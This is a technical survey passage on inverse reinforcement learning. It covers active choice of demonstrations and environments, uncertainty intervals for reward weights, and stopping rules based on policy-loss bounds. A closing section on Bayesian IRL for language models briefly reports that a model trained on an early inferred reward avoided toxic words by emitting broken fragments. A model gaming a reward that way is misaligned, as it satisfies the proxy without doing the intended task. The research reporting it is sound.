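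Halving the error for a softmax demonstrator takes four times as many observed choices, however well the observer picks the situations. Picking well can help much more when the demonstrator never errs. In the two-target corridor, suppose the observer first asks about the halfway position. The walker goes to A, so w_A is at least 0.5. The observer then asks about the position six steps from A, where the walker goes to B, and the one five steps from A, where it goes to A. After these three questions, w_A must lie between 0.552 and 0.604. An observer who drew positions at random would need 10.5 questions on average to see the positions six and five steps from A.

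Each question the observer chooses can halve the remaining possibilities, so the advantage of choosing grows with the precision required. If the observer of the emergency doctor could choose each patient's probability of a heart attack, seven patients would be enough to estimate the doctor's threshold to within 0.005. The guarantee for patients observed as they come requires 738. *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Melo and Lopes, builds an IRL algorithm on this kind of search and derives a bound on the number of samples it needs.

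Judging which observations are informative requires an estimate of the weights, which is what the observations are meant to provide. Suppose η is 100 and the observer guesses that w_A is 0.4 when it is really 0.6. Under the guess, the best position to observe is two steps from A, where the walker would step towards A 53% of the time and each choice would provide 200 units of information. In fact, the walker steps towards A there 99.7% of the time, and each choice provides 2.5 units. The observer can soon detect this mistake, because five steps in a row towards A would have a probability of only 4% under the guess. Other rules for choosing observations can keep the observer on an uninformative state forever.

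### Asking where the policy is least certain

Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) introduced such questions to IRL in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their learner picks a state and asks the demonstrator for an action there. It works from a Bayesian distribution over rewards, in which every plausible reward predicts a probability for each action. For one action in one state, the learner sorts these predicted probabilities into equal intervals and computes

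−Σ_k q_k log q_k

where q_k is the share of the distribution that falls in interval k. This entropy is zero if all the plausible rewards agree on the interval, and highest if they are spread evenly over all of them. The learner asks about the state where the entropy is highest. It never has to commit to a single estimate of the reward, because the score takes in all the plausible ones, but it needs a prior and must update the distribution after every answer.

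Lopes and colleagues designed an algorithm to match the accuracy of existing methods with fewer samples, and illustrated it on several simulated problems of varying complexity. According to Brown and Niekum, its questions did about as well as random ones in the complex problems. The pair found much the same in their own comparison, on 100 random grids, each with 100 cells and 10 features. Three rules for choosing questions performed similarly at first, but the entropy rule ended up no better than random. The other two did better on later questions. One selected questions by the largest expected change in the distribution over rewards, and the other by where the learner's policy might lose the most.

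One reason for the weak results is that entropy measures how much the plausible rewards differ, and a single answer may do little to show which is right. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two states, two actions in each, and η = 2. In one state, the first action earns 5 or 7 with equal probability, and the second earns 1. In the other state, each action earns 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. The entropy is 1 bit in the first state and 0.86 bits in the second, so the learner asks about the first, where it already knows the better action.

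That question is a poor choice even when the goal is to recover the rewards themselves. The demonstrator errs about once in 3,000 choices if the first action earns 5 and about once in 160,000 if it earns 7, so one answer gives about 0.00015 bits of information on average. An answer in the other state gives 0.085 bits, more than 500 times as much.

The example works only if the learner distinguishes nearly equal probabilities. With ten intervals, the number Bajgar and colleagues use in their experiments, both predictions for the first state fall in the top interval, so the entropy there is zero. But the example would still work with ten intervals if the first action were better by either 0.5 or 1.5. The predictions would then be 73% and 95%, and the entropy would again be 1 bit. The answer would help the learner recover the rewards, but not act better.

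### Separating information from noise

Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) propose a rule that starts each demonstration where the demonstrator's actions should be hardest to predict. For single choices in the one-target corridor, that is the position farthest from the target, where the walker's steps are closest to random. Suppose η = 10 and the weight is either 0.5 or 1. The entropy of the walker's next step is 0.73 bits one step from the target and 0.995 bits at 21 steps. But observing that step gives 0.025 bits of information about the weight at the nearer position and only 0.0006 bits at the farther one, so the rule selects a position that provides about a fortieth as much information.

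Bajgar and colleagues show that the rule can prevent learning altogether. Their grid contains a "jail" cell that the demonstrator cannot leave. All actions there are equally good, so the demonstrator chooses at random, and the rule keeps asking about the jail. They replace it with the expected information gain, which for a single choice is

H(average prediction) − average of H(prediction under each reward)

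where H is the entropy of the next action. The subtraction removes the unpredictability that would remain even if the learner knew the reward. In the jail the two terms are equal and the score is zero. With this score, the learner found an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs on that grid.

A learner that only needs to act well can also skip questions about rewards that do not affect its decisions. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019) has the learner ask about the states where its current policy might lose the most, measured by a high percentile of the loss over the plausible rewards. In one of the paper's grids, every route from the cells on the right side must cross a blue feature. The learner stops asking about those cells, whereas the entropy rule keeps choosing them.

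This can still lead the learner to ask about the wrong state, because a loss that starts in one state may come from a bad choice in a later one. In another example from Bajgar and colleagues, one action in the first state earns 2 and the other −2. Both lead to a second state, where one action earns 10 and the other −10. The learner doesn't know which action is better in either state. With γ = 0.9, the possible loss is 11 from the first state and 10 from the second, so the learner asks about the first. If half the runs start in each state, that answer reduces the expected loss from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas an answer in the second state would reduce it to 1.

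Bajgar and colleagues therefore score the loss from each single decision, assuming optimal behaviour afterwards. For every state and alternative action, they classify the learner's choice as correct, approximately correct (a loss below ε(1 − γ)) or incorrect, and ask where the answer should give the most information about these labels. If the policy is not yet good enough, some state must offer at least a minimum amount of information. The total uncertainty about the labels is finite, so dividing it by that minimum bounds the expected number of questions:

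N ≤ 4 log(3) A³(A − 1)⁴S² / [δ(1 − e^(−η(1−γ)ε))²]

S is the number of states, A is the number of actions, ε is the acceptable policy loss, and δ is the acceptable probability, under the learner's own distribution over rewards, that the loss exceeds ε. For small ε, the bound grows as 1/ε².

With 100 states, five actions, γ = 0.9, η = 4 and ε = δ = 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion questions. In simulations with those settings and only two starting cells, a version of the score that weights frequently visited states more heavily met the same standard by the 50th question. Bajgar and colleagues do not claim the bound is tight. It is useful mainly because it means the learner cannot get stuck in a jail while its policy is still inadequate. Like Lopes and colleagues, they deal with the circularity by averaging over plausible rewards, and they assume the learner knows η and the transitions.

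In that grid, the questions that most improved the policy were not the ones that most improved the reward estimates. On a smaller grid where demonstrations could start in any cell, both scores did similarly well on both goals, and about as well as the risk-aware rule. Expected information about the reward is the better score for recovering accurate weights, because a score based on policy loss gives no reason to request more demonstrations once the decisions are right.

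### A teacher who already knows the weights

A teacher who knows the true weights can choose demonstrations without circularity. *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks* (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) considers a teacher who never errs. Each demonstrated action rules out a half-space of weights, as in the corridor with tipping weights. The paper's algorithm draws random weights from a box, counts how many are compatible with the demonstrations so far, and adds the demonstration that rules out the most of those that remain.

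This greedy method is guaranteed to rule out at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the volume of possible weights that the best set of the same size would rule out. The guarantee is modest, because even a small remaining volume can contain weights far from the true ones.

Cakmak and Lopes tested an algorithm that chooses where demonstrations start on four navigation tasks with three features. In two of the tasks, one demonstration was enough if it started where the demonstrator had to choose between a long and a short route that were almost equally good. In the other two, the demonstrator chose between two goals, and one demonstration could not show whether it was attracted to one goal or avoiding the other. The algorithm therefore chose starting points near where the demonstrator's choice switches from one goal to the other. With random starting points, learners needed about 16 times as many demonstrations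 to do similarly well in the first two tasks and about eight times as many in the other two. Human teachers also chose more informative demonstrations after Cakmak and Lopes explained the idea to them.

Brown and Niekum point out a flaw in measuring uncertainty by volume. If the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state, the remaining weights lie on a flat surface with no volume, so the algorithm stops. But many different weights may still be possible, because with eight features that surface can have seven dimensions.

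Their own algorithm looks for demonstrations that together imply the same constraints on the weights as the complete policy. It computes the optimal policy and the feature totals that follow each action, lists the resulting constraints, each of which is a half-space of possible weights, and removes the redundant ones by linear programming. It then generates trajectories from each starting state and repeatedly picks the one that covers the most constraints not yet covered. This selection method is a standard approximation for the set cover problem, so it may select somewhat more demonstrations than the minimum.

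On the 20 random grids where the set cover method needed about 17 state-action pairs, the volume method stopped after five to eight, depending on how many random weights it drew. Learners given those smaller sets chose the wrong action in 19% to 31% of the cells, compared with 0.7% for the set cover method. The volume method also took between nine minutes and almost three hours per grid, while the set cover method took about a second.

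The 17 pairs only narrow the weights down to a set that all produce the same behaviour. The teacher must already know the weights, so the method suits someone training a robot but not a psychologist trying to measure what a person wants. It also serves as a benchmark for active learners, and in Brown and Niekum's comparison the risk-aware questions came close to matching it.

A learner can infer more from demonstrations chosen by a teacher if it knows that the teacher chose them. Brown and Niekum multiply the usual likelihood by a factor that is lower for rewards the demonstrations would teach poorly. For example, if the teacher could have shown a preference between two colours by taking a different route and didn't, the learner infers that the teacher probably has no such preference. In a simulated task of sorting balls into four bins, this learner needed fewer demonstrations than one that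 used the usual likelihood alone.

With a softmax demonstrator, the teacher has to choose the states before seeing the actions, so that each action is still a random draw from the demonstrator's policy and the usual likelihood is correct. If the teacher instead recorded many choices next to the target in the one-target corridor and showed the learner only the steps onto the target, the data would contain no mistakes and the estimated weight would be infinite.

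### Choosing the environment

Some weights cannot be recovered from demonstrations in a single environment, whichever states the demonstrator starts from, and can only be revealed by changing the environment. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) consider a learner with a fixed set of environments that have the same reward but different transitions or starting states. In each round, the learner picks an environment and watches one or more trajectories there. The goal is to infer a reward whose optimal policy does well in every environment in the set.

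The method uses the curvature of an environment's optimal value to measure how much demonstrations there can reveal about the reward weights. The slope of the optimal value with respect to a weight is the total amount of the corresponding feature that the demonstrator collects, and the curvature is how quickly that total changes as the weights change. If a change in the weights does not alter what the demonstrator collects, the curvature is zero and demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal the change. For the softmax demonstrators in the study, the curvature equals a trajectory's Fisher information divided by η.

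In the example with states A, B and C, a change in the weights that keeps w_A + w_B/0.9 constant has curvature only if the walker can stay in B. If nine out of ten environments lacked that option, a learner that cycled through all ten would collect only a tenth of its demonstrations in the environment where it could learn how the sum divides between its two terms.

Villin and colleagues score an environment by comparing the curvature it offers with the curvature collected so far:

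g(P) = the largest value, over all combinations of weights v, of (vᵀH_P v)/(vᵀH v)

H_P is the curvature in environment P, and H is the sum of the curvatures from all earlier rounds. The score is high if P reveals a combination of weights that the learner knows little about. Villin and colleagues prove that the policy loss in each environment is at most its score times the squared radius of the confidence region for the weights, so the bound is largest in the environment with the highest score.

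The circularity returns here because the curvature depends on the true weights. The algorithm therefore starts by cycling through all the environments, which requires no estimate. Once the estimate is reliable enough for the estimated curvatures to be roughly right, the learner switches to the environment with the highest score and updates the estimate after each round. After n rounds with m trajectories each, the policy loss in any environment in the set is at most of order

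d*·d/(nm)

up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weight combinations that the set can reveal and d* is a related number that grows when transitions are random. The loss includes the demonstrator's bonus for randomness, so the 1/(nm) rate matches the fast rate for a single environment. The number of environments affects only the length of the first phase. For cycling, the same analysis has the number of environments in place of d, so active choice has the better guarantee when there are more environments than combinations to learn.

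In an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for combinations that cannot be identified from any of the available environments. More demonstrations do not reduce this bias, which is the same kind of limit as in the three-state example.

The proof requires a very long first phase. With three features bounded by one, η = 1, deterministic transitions, 20-step runs and 95% confidence, this phase needs more than 250,000 trajectories, even if each is as informative as the assumptions permit. In their experiments, Villin and colleagues instead gave the first phase a third of the budget. They also tested a version without it, and the score that counts the gain over all combinations of weights worked best.

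They first generated sets of ten random environments with 20 states and five actions, and gave each method 100 demonstrations. When the environments were equivalent, so that each revealed the same things about the reward, active choice had no advantage. When all the environments were about equally different from one another, the algorithm chose them about equally often, much as cycling would. It helped most when some environments were similar and others unusual. This table shows the largest policy loss, multiplied by 100, over 1,000 new environments:

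| Method | Trained on evenly different environments | Trained on unevenly different environments |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice, no first phase | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for designing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling throughout | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

In the first column, having several environments matters far more than choosing among them. In the second, active choice reduces the loss by about a third compared with cycling, but the loss is still large. Copying the expert's actions from a single environment, without inferring any reward, gave a loss of 20.01, about as good as cycling through all ten.

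The gain was larger on a set of 100 random mazes, each with 49 cells and three goals. Active choice without the first phase needed only 20 trajectories to reach the loss that cycling reached with 100. The version with a first phase caught up after about 60 trajectories. Cycling is at a particular disadvantage here because 100 trajectories allow only one visit to each maze, so a third of the trajectories cover only a third of the mazes.

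The algorithm often chose mazes in which walls blocked every goal. With no reachable goal, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that all the ordinary cells it could reach had the same reward. The learner had not assumed that only the goals mattered, so one such maze settled many weights at once. An observer who already knew that only the three goals had any reward would learn nothing from it.

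Bergerault and colleagues study games in which the leader's strategy serves as the environment. They prove that in some of these games, a leader who sees responses to only one strategy cannot guarantee a loss below a fixed level, even with unlimited responses. A leader who keeps choosing informative strategies can reduce the loss to order d/√K after K responses, where d is the number of features.

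### When the observer cannot place the demonstrator

Many demonstrators cannot start wherever the observer chooses. An observer who can only wait for the walker to meet opposing targets gets none of the 63-fold saving. Even when the observer can choose the starting point, people may find isolated questions awkward. Bajgar and colleagues point out that a driver would rather drive for a while in a simulator than label unrelated snapshots, so their method can also choose only the starting state and score the whole trajectory expected to follow.

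A learner may also have to reach a state before it can ask the expert about it. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Krause and Ramponi, 2022) studies such a learner, which also doesn't know the transitions. The learner treats its uncertainty about each state and action as a reward and plans a route to maximize the total. That uncertainty depends mainly on the number of visits, so the learner can start without an estimate of the expert's reward. The full algorithm later uses such an estimate to rule out clearly bad routes, and chooses the policy that should leave the least uncertainty after the next batch of runs.

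The worst-case guarantee is of the same order as for a learner who can jump to any state and samples them all evenly, H⁵SA/ε² for runs of H steps. In simulations, travelling was sometimes expensive. The next table shows the average number of samples Lindner and colleagues needed to bring the policy loss below 40% of the largest possible loss:

| Environment | Jump to any state, sampled evenly | Random exploration | Active exploration |
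|---|---|---|---|
| Four paths | 1,900 | 17,840 | 10,780 |
| Double chain | 1,980 | 23,640 | 11,580 |
| Chain | 78 | 161 | 142 |
| Grid | 43 | 45 | 48 |
| Random transitions | 22 | 22 | 21 |

In the first two environments, active exploration needed 40% to 50% fewer samples than random exploration, but still about six times as many as a learner that could jump. On the grid and with random transitions, all three did about equally well. Some of these samples are used to learn the transitions, so an observer who already knows them could need a quite different number. A simpler version of active exploration, which went wherever its current uncertainty was greatest, needed 24,180 samples on the four paths, more than random exploration.

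Experimenters studying walking cannot easily make people start a step in a chosen position, but they can arrange the surrounding objects so that a walker's goals conflict more often. On an ordinary street, observers can at least choose to record in crowded places.

Which choices are best to observe depends on what the observer treats as unknown. In the one-target corridor with η = 10, an observer who knows the discount factor should watch only choices made one step from the target, but those choices can't reveal whether the discount factor is wrong. Splitting the observations between one step and 11 steps takes about 60% more choices, but it gives the observer a chance to notice a wrong discount factor, because the two distances would then imply different weights.

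## How can a learner tell that it has enough data?

A learner observing real demonstrators doesn't know their true weights, so it has to judge from the data whether its estimates are good enough. Statisticians have several standard ways to compute an uncertainty interval for an estimated weight. Robotics researchers have also developed stopping rules, most of which bound the policy loss rather than the error in the weights.

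### Putting an interval around a weight

Suppose an observer records 100 choices that the corridor walker makes one step from the target, with η = 10 and γ = 0.9. The walker steps onto the target 87 times, so the estimated log-odds of doing so are ln(87/13) = 1.90. Dividing by 10 × 0.19 gives an estimated weight of 1.00.

The quickest way to compute a confidence interval is from the Fisher information at the estimate. Each choice contributes 0.408, so 100 choices give a total of 40.8 and a standard error of 1/√40.8, or 0.157. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate. With several weights, the observer adds up the information matrices, inverts the total and takes the square root of each diagonal entry to get each weight's standard error.

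The bootstrap replaces the formula with resampling. The observer draws 100 choices at random from the record, putting each one back before drawing the next, and estimates the weight again. After thousands of repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows roughly how much an estimate would vary from one new record to another. *Toward Optimal Statistical Inference in Noisy Linear Quadratic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes two ways to turn the estimates into an interval. One takes the range that contains the middle 95% of them, and the other uses their standard deviation as the standard error.

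A Bayesian observer gets the interval from the posterior distribution. With one weight, the observer can evaluate the likelihood times the prior on a fine grid. Larger problems usually need an approximation, because the posterior has an exact formula only in a few special cases (*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) takes a random walk through the possible weights and spends more time where the posterior is high. Variational methods fit a simpler distribution, such as a bell curve, to the posterior.

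| Method | 95% interval for the weight |
|---|---|
| Fisher information | 0.69 to 1.31 |
| Bootstrap, middle 95% of estimates | 0.73 to 1.36 |
| Bootstrap, standard deviation | 0.68 to 1.32 |
| Posterior with a flat prior | 0.72 to 1.35 |

The four intervals are nearly the same. The second and fourth extend further above the estimate than below it, because the data constrain high weights less tightly than low ones.

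The methods differ more when the record is short. If the walker steps onto the target 20 times out of 20, the estimated weight is infinite. Every bootstrap sample is then identical to the record, so the bootstrap gives a zero-width interval around an infinite weight. The flat prior doesn't produce a valid posterior either, so the observer needs a prior that makes very large weights unlikely. *Statistical Bootstrapping for Uncertainty Estimation in Off-Policy Evaluation* (Kostrikov and Nachum, 2020) shows that bootstrap intervals for the value of a policy are correct when the data are plentiful and cover enough of the problem, but warns that practical data often fail these conditions.

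### What the intervals take for granted

All four intervals are calculated on the assumption that the softmax model and its η are correct. If either is wrong, more data narrow the interval around the wrong weight, as they did for the walker with lapses.

Treating dependent choices as independent is a common mistake, and the bootstrap can correct it by resampling related choices together. *HMM for Discovering Decision-Making Dynamics Using Reinforcement Learning Experiments* (2024) resamples whole subjects, keeping each person's choices together. In the virtual-reality study, this would give an interval for the average weights of the 25 people. For one person's weights, the observer could resample stretches of walking long enough to contain several separate decisions. Resampling single state-action pairs would make the interval too narrow, as the information formula does.

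Stopping based on repeated checks can change how often an ordinary 95% interval contains the true weight, because the 95% figure assumes that the observer fixed the number of choices in advance. For example, an observer might stop as soon as the standard error reaches 0.1. This takes 214 choices if the estimate is 0.9 and 283 if it is 1.1, so the observer stops sooner when the record makes the weight look too small. A Bayesian posterior does not have this problem if the prior and the demonstrator model are both right.

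Villin and colleagues account for repeated checks by constructing a confidence region and proving that it holds for all later rounds at once, even though the learner uses earlier results to choose the next environment. The region is an ellipsoid, narrow for combinations of weights that the demonstrations have revealed well and wide for the others. The guarantee begins only once the learner has enough information about every combination that the environments can reveal. They assume that η is known, but show that if the assumed value is wrong, their guarantees still hold with an extra error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

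When the reward is too flexible to reduce to a few weights, an observer may still want a confidence interval for a single quantity that depends on the reward. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) develops debiased estimates of such quantities, including the value of a fixed policy, after normalising the reward to make it unique.

### Predicting choices held back from the fit

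Testing a model on held-out choices, as Zhang and colleagues did with each person's fourth trial, can show that the model is bad, but it is much less useful for deciding whether the weights are accurate.

In the corridor, every positive weight predicts that the walker will step onto the target, which it does 87% of the time. The share of correct predictions therefore reaches its maximum as soon as the estimate is above zero. The log loss, which is the negative of the average log-likelihood, is more sensitive because it depends on the predicted probabilities. It is 0.693 per choice at a weight of zero, 0.451 at 0.5, 0.396 at 0.8 and 0.387 at the true weight of 1. An estimate that is 20% too low therefore gives 97% of the improvement that the true weight gives over a weight of zero.

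A learner would need about 3,600 held-out choices to distinguish a weight of 0.9 from the true weight of 1 by log loss, at two standard errors. Estimating the weight directly from 980 choices would give a standard error of 0.05, which separates the two values equally well. Held-out performance can therefore plateau long before the weight estimate is precise.

*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that errors in an estimated policy generally carry over into the reward, because the reward is recovered by working backwards from that policy. How much the errors grow depends on the state. An error of one percentage point in the predicted probability corresponds to a weight error of about 0.05 one step from the target, but 0.18 at 21 steps.

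### A bound on what the learner might lose

Someone training a robot may only need to know that it will perform well. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) gives a method for bounding the policy loss. It draws many plausible rewards from the posterior by MCMC, calculates how much the robot's policy would lose under each one, and sorts the losses from smallest to largest. The 95% value-at-risk is the loss that 95% of the plausible rewards do not exceed. Because the number of samples is finite, the method takes a slightly higher loss as its bound. With 1,000 samples, it uses the 961st loss instead of the 950th, which gives 95% confidence that the bound is at least the true value-at-risk. This calculation treats the samples as independent, but successive MCMC samples resemble one another, so more of them are needed for the same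 confidence.

They tested the bound on 200 random grids of 81 cells with eight features and γ = 0.9. Each demonstration was a path of 100 steps, and the robot used a policy from Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. For comparison, they turned Syed and Schapire's sample-size formula into a bound on the loss after a given number of demonstrations.

| Demonstrations | 95% value-at-risk bound | Bound from Syed and Schapire's formula |
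|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 142.6 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 63.8 |
| 9 | 0.13 | 47.5 |
| 23,146 | not run | 0.94 |

No policy can lose more than 10 in these grids, so the older bound is uninformative until the robot has seen about 200 demonstrations. The new bound was at least as large as the true loss in 98% of cases.

However, the older bound covers the worst reward that the feature totals allow, while the value-at-risk bound ignores the least favourable 5% of the posterior and depends on the softmax model. In a second test, the demonstrator moved at random on 20% of its steps. The value-at-risk bound was reliable when the learner assumed an inverse temperature above 1 and up to 10, but at 50 it was often below the true loss. A learner that overestimates the demonstrator's reliability can therefore stop collecting demonstrations too soon.

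In a driving simulation, the value-at-risk bound also ranked three policies correctly from one demonstration of safe driving. The bound on loss was 0.85 for a safe driver, 1.09 for one that ignored other cars and 2.44 for one that tried to hit them. A worst-case comparison of feature totals ranked the safe driver last, because its preference for the right lane moved its totals further from the demonstration's than collisions moved the other drivers' totals.

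### Stopping when the bound is low enough

Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this bound into a stopping rule. After each demonstration, the robot updates its posterior, finds the most probable reward and computes the best policy for it. It samples rewards from the posterior to calculate the value-at-risk bound for that policy. If the bound is above a threshold chosen by the user, the robot asks for another demonstration.

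A threshold in units of reward would be hard to interpret, because multiplying every weight by ten multiplies the loss by ten. Trinh and colleagues therefore divide the loss by what a policy that acts at random would lose:

normalised loss = (V_best − V_robot) / (V_best − V_random)

Each V is the expected total reward under the sampled reward function. A threshold of 0.3 means the robot's expected reward may fall below optimal by at most 30% of the gap between optimal and random behaviour.

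The second definition of sufficiency applies when the robot already has a safe but mediocre policy:

improvement = (V_robot − V_baseline) / V_baseline

Here the robot stops when a lower bound on its percentage improvement over a baseline exceeds the threshold. This measure works only if the baseline's value is positive. If the baseline earns −10 and the robot earns −5, the formula gives −50% even though the robot did better. Adding a constant to every reward also changes the percentage, but not the normalised loss.

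Trinh and colleagues simulated two discrete tasks, a grid world and driving on a looped road, and two continuous ones, landing a spacecraft and guiding a robot around lava. A demonstration was one state-action pair in the discrete tasks and a whole trajectory in the continuous ones. They compared their rule with two simpler rules. Under the convergence rule, the learner stops when its policy has stayed the same for several demonstrations. Under the validation rule, the learner sets aside some demonstrations and stops when its policy matches all of them.

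They scored how well each rule recognised that the loss was within the threshold. The F1 score they used falls when the robot stops too early and when it fails to stop although its policy is already good enough. A score of 1 means it made neither mistake. They pooled the results within each type of task:

| | Discrete tasks | Continuous tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations needed | About 67% of the states | About 6 trajectories |
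| F1 score, loss rule | Near 1.00 at every threshold | High |
| F1 score, 20% improvement | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| F1 score, 60% improvement | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The convergence rule was less accurate than the loss rule in both kinds of task. It needed somewhat fewer demonstrations in the discrete tasks but more in the continuous ones. It can stop just because the demonstrator keeps repeating itself, even when the posterior is still wide and the loss rule would require more demonstrations. The validation rule's F1 scores did not differ significantly from the loss rule's, but it needed more demonstrations in both kinds of task. It also works poorly with noisy demonstrators, because even a perfect model of the corridor walker would match ten held-out steps in a row only 25% of the time.

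In the discrete tasks, letting the robot choose the states for demonstrations, as in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced the number of demonstrations by about 13%. In a separate test, the robot wrongly declared that it had enough data less than 5% of the time, as long as fewer than about 20% of the demonstrations were suboptimal.

Eleven people then taught the robot in the two discrete tasks, with a loss threshold of 0.3. They didn't know which stopping rule the robot was using, and they rated its final policy from 1 to 5.

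| | Loss rule | Convergence | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid world, share of states demonstrated | 22% | 45% | 64% |
| Grid world, rating | 4.31 | 3.47 | 4.00 |
| Driving, share of states demonstrated | 25% | 69% | 60% |
| Driving, rating | 4.15 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

The differences in the number of demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. With so few participants, the study can't show that the loss rule produced better policies. Participants did teach efficiently, since the rule needed over 60% fewer demonstrations from them than in the simulations. Trinh and colleagues think participants chose more informative states than the random ones in the simulations, although 14% of participants' demonstrations in the grid world and 8% in driving were suboptimal.

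### Low loss with uncertain weights

None of these results measures the error in the weights, and a learner that uses a stopping rule based on policy loss can stop collecting data while that error is still large.

In the corridor with targets A and B eight steps apart, suppose the true weights are 0.9 and 0.1, η is 10, and the observer watches choices made right beside B. An agent that acts on the estimate loses nothing if w_A is above 0.653. If the estimate is close to the truth, the observer can be 95% sure that w_A is above 0.653 after about 24 choices, when the standard error is still 0.15. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes about 214 choices, nine times as many.

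Stopping after 24 is sensible if the agent will work in the same corridor. This also holds for larger problems if the robot will face the same transitions and mix of starting states. The mix matters because Trinh and colleagues average the loss over starting states, so a low average can hide a large loss from a starting state that rarely occurs.

The remaining uncertainty can matter in a new environment. Suppose the agent moves to a corridor with the targets 16 steps apart. Right beside B, it should now step towards A only if w_A is above 0.814. With an estimate of 0.9, the agent still goes to A. But 0.75 is only one standard error lower, and if that is the true weight, the agent would collect 0.17 by going to A instead of 0.25 by going to B.

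Villin and colleagues found a more severe failure. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), a form of the adversarial method that Zhou and colleagues study, did about as well as the other methods when all the environments gave the same information about the reward. When GAIL learned from one environment in a set whose environments differed unevenly, its largest loss in new environments was 0.96, almost five times the loss from copying the expert's actions.

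A designer who can list the environments where the robot will work could calculate the bound in each and keep collecting demonstrations until the highest bound is acceptable. If the aim is to measure how much a person cares about obstacles, the learner should stop when the interval for the obstacle weight is narrow enough, whatever the policy loss. Trinh and colleagues suggest testing posterior entropy as a stopping rule, which would be closer to this aim, but entropy measures total uncertainty, so it can fall while one weight stays almost unknown.

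### Reward posteriors for language models

That limitation matters when there are thousands of weights. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) apply Bayesian IRL to language models. They train a model to produce less toxic text, then pair its continuation of each prompt with one from the original model. The reward is a weighted sum of features from a language model's internal representation of the text, and the likelihood assumes that the trained model's continuation usually has the higher reward. They use a toxicity classifier as the true reward, so they can check the inferred reward against it.

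The width of the posterior can be measured by its log-determinant, which here is the sum of the logarithms of the weights' variances. A lower value means a narrower posterior. For Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, fitting the reward in a single round gave a log-determinant of −196, while fitting it over five rounds, with each posterior used as the next prior, gave −897. The share of pairs that the reward ranked correctly was almost the same, at 76.0% after one round and 75.2% after five, so ranking accuracy did not reflect the difference in posterior width.

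Much of the narrowing in the posterior could come from the approximation rather than from additional data. Accuracy rose over the five rounds but still ended below that of the single-round fit, so the single round was probably not just the first of the five and may have used all the data. If it did, exact Bayesian updating would give the same posterior whether the data arrived in one batch or five. The narrowing is also modest for each weight. If the features have the model's full 2,048 dimensions, the typical standard deviation fell by only about 16%.

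The approximation also treats the weights as independent. For two goals whose Q-values have a correlation of 0.99, this makes each weight's standard deviation about seven times too small. If the correlation is perfect, the separate weights are not identifiable, yet the approximate posterior still narrows around both. A falling log-determinant is therefore not evidence that the weights are identifiable.

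Training on the inferred rewards gives stronger evidence that additional rounds helped. With the reward from the first round, the language model learned to avoid toxic words by producing broken fragments. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote coherent text, and its toxicity fell about as much as that of a model trained on the true reward. Optimising a reward pushes the model towards text unlike the original pairs, so this is a harder test than ranking more pairs of the same kind. The test still measures behaviour, though, and Bou and colleagues don't report the error in the individual weights.
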